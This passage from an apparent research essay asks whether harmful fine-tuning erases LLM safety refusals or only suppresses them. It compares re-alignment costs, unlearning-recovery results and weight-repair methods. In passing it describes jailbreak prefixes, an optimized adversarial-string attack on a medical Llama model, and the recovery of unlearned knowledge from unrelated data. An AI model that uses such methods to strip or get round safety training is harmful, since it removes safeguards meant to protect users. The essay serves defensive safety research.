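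SCRUB had by far the lowest cost, but we can't conclude that it left the most knowledge of the forgotten class intact. By the time its networks recognized that class, they misclassified every image from the other classes. They were probably assigning almost every image to the forgotten class. A chat model that learned to refuse everything would look just as easy to repair.

None of the three Amnesiac networks relearned the class, whereas seven of the ten networks that had never seen it learned it. If the method had only removed the class, both groups should have learned it about equally fast. Three runs are few, but the method may have added an obstacle to learning the class. A cost above the reference therefore needs some explanation besides removal.

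### High costs without removal

One possible obstacle is a competing habit, such as the compliance that harmful fine-tuning teaches. Another is general damage to the model.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how misleading general damage can be. They made Yi-6B, an open language model, forget collections of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in 100 successive steps. Their simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less probable. The table compares two runs that differ only in learning rate. After each run, the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten text.

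| Accuracy on | Original | Lower rate, unlearned | Lower rate, retrained | Higher rate, unlearned | Higher rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten text | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Text to be kept | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 73.1% | 19.6% | 70.2% | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| School mathematics | 39.6% | 0.0% | 39.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before retraining, both models did almost equally badly on commonsense questions and mathematics. After retraining, the model from the lower learning rate recovered almost completely. The other recovered almost none of its abilities, even those the researchers had never meant it to forget. Its failure to relearn the abstracts and code is therefore not evidence that they were selectively removed.

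The models' activations differed between the two cases before retraining. For each layer, Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activation had moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions of variation. Averaged over layers, the distance was about 12 for the model that later recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

General damage could matter for refusals too, because the fine-tuning that weakened them sometimes brought Llama's general knowledge close to guessing. To check for it, a researcher could teach the weakened model and the reference an unrelated rule of similar difficulty, such as answering questions about the weather with one fixed sentence. An adjusted cost would then be

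[N(weakened, refusals) / N(reference, refusals)] ÷ [N(weakened, new rule) / N(reference, new rule)].

Suppose the weakened model needs 40 examples to relearn refusals and the reference model needs 20. If they need 30 and 15 examples for the weather rule, the weakened model needs twice as many for both tasks, so the adjusted cost is 1. The weakened model is then a slower learner in general, and the extra examples it needs for refusals are not evidence of a problem specific to refusals.

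The wrong retraining data can also make the cost look high. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a method that changes mainly the weights most responsible for the forgotten text. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, while accuracy on the text to be kept fell less, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Retraining on unrelated data raised accuracy on the forgotten text to just 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they had excluded the forgotten text from the retraining. In their main experiments, as little as 10% of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance.

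### Recovery from unrelated data

A model can sometimes recover a great deal of what it forgot if it is retrained on enough unrelated data. Xu and colleagues compared different kinds of retraining data in a run where gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the forgotten text to zero. The amounts of retraining data are percentages of the size of the forgotten collection.

| Amount of retraining data | Forgotten text | Text to be kept | Unrelated data |
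|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The model seems to have retained the forgotten text, because its accuracy recovered after retraining on unrelated data that contained none of it. But the retraining may also have repaired a general ability to read abstracts and code, which would raise accuracy even on documents the model had never seen. Testing a model trained without the forgotten text would show how much of the 65.7% is due to memory, but Xu and colleagues consider training one too expensive.

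Changing only the prompt, by rephrasing the input, adding a jailbreak prefix or showing five examples, raised accuracy on the forgotten text to at most 0.03%, although retraining on that text could restore it almost completely. So when a prompt fails to bring refusals back, we can't conclude that the safety training is gone.

Work on factual questions gives clearer evidence about unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites Deeb and Roger's earlier finding that training on subjects such as chemistry could restore a model's unlearned knowledge of business. To find out what makes such data effective, Yoon, Hong and colleagues used questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They had a model based on Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn everything about ten of them, then tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names.

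One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The second set shared no author with the test but had nearly the same wording. The researchers measured similarity as

1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

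On average, similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought the forgotten names back. Even many updates on the questions about the same authors didn't, even though those questions could contain the missing names, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The model seems to have kept the names but lost the tendency to give them when asked for an author's name.

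Earlier work had concluded that data on the same topic restores the most. Yoon and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so models trained on the larger ones received more updates. When they gave each model the same number of updates and compared the models' best scores during training, most of the difference disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

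These results suggest a stronger test for refusals, in which the repair data contain nothing about harm. A researcher could retrain the weakened model only on harmless requests that it has to decline because it can't fulfill them, such as a request to make a phone call. If it then refused harmful requests again but still answered ordinary ones, it would not have learned the difference from those examples. The never-aligned reference would need the same training, because it might also start refusing harmful requests, even without earlier safety training. A difference between the two models would be good evidence that fine-tuning had suppressed the safety training rather than erased it.

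The wording of refusals may also matter in ordinary re-alignment, such as when Zheng and colleagues used refusals in the original model's own words. Researchers should therefore test several styles of refusal on both the weakened model and the reference.

### Repairs that borrow from the original model

Some methods restore refusals without retraining by copying something from the original model. They can be useful in practice, but they provide little evidence about what the weakened model kept.

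*Spectral Unforgetting* rebuilds each weight matrix as

W_repaired = W_original + Δ_filtered,

where Δ_filtered is the part of the fine-tuning update that passes a noise filter. After fine-tuning on a test of commonsense reasoning, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 81.0% in Qwen3.5-4B, and the repair raised them to 94.5%. In Llama-3.2-3B they fell from 88.0% to 75.5% and rose to 84.0%. But if the filter removed the whole update, the result would be the original model. Its refusals would return even if fine-tuning had destroyed every trace of them.

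Removing the two strongest directions of a harmful update also moves the weights partway back to the original, so the same objection applies, though less strongly. The less of the update a researcher has to undo, the more the restored refusals must depend on what the fine-tuned model still had.

In its simplest form, the repair in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* uses the original model's refusal direction r to change a weight matrix W to

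W + α r rᵀW,

which amplifies whatever the layer already produces along r. The researchers tested this on a medical version of Llama-2-7b-chat, using an attack that adds a specially optimized string of characters to harmful requests. Amplifying the original model's direction lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. When they used the direction found in the medical model itself, it fell only to 25%.

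The second version is the fairer test of what survived because it uses nothing from the original model. Its effect was weaker, but that doesn't prove the refusal structure was gone. The researchers found that amplifying the medical model's own direction did less to single out harmful requests just before the answer. They also found that fine-tuning had weakened both directions about equally, with the medical model still producing about three quarters of the original signal along each on harmful requests. These measurements come from the weakened model itself, so they are better evidence of survival than the successful repair.

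### Reading the cost together with internal evidence

Re-alignment cost and internal evidence can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Internal evidence here means signs that the weakened model can still turn a recognized harm into a refusal, and does so better than the never-aligned reference. A patching experiment would count if the weakened model's later layers turned activations from a healthy model into a refusal more often than the reference's later layers did. A probe that detects only harmfulness doesn't count, because it also works on base models.

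We can't yet assign any of the refusal repairs to a row of the table, because none has a measured reference cost. The table also applies only if the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

| Re-alignment cost | Internal evidence present | Internal evidence absent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (clearly below the never-aligned reference) | Supports suppression. Small savings would suggest that only part of the structure survived. | Supports the survival of something that helps with relearning, but perhaps only general features. The internal test may also have missed the link to refusal. |
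| High (equal to or above the reference) | Supports survival of a structure that the repair couldn't easily use. A competing habit, general damage or unsuitable repair data could be the cause. | Supports removal if the cost is about equal to the reference and the model learns other rules normally. A cost above the reference suggests an added obstacle, with or without removal. |
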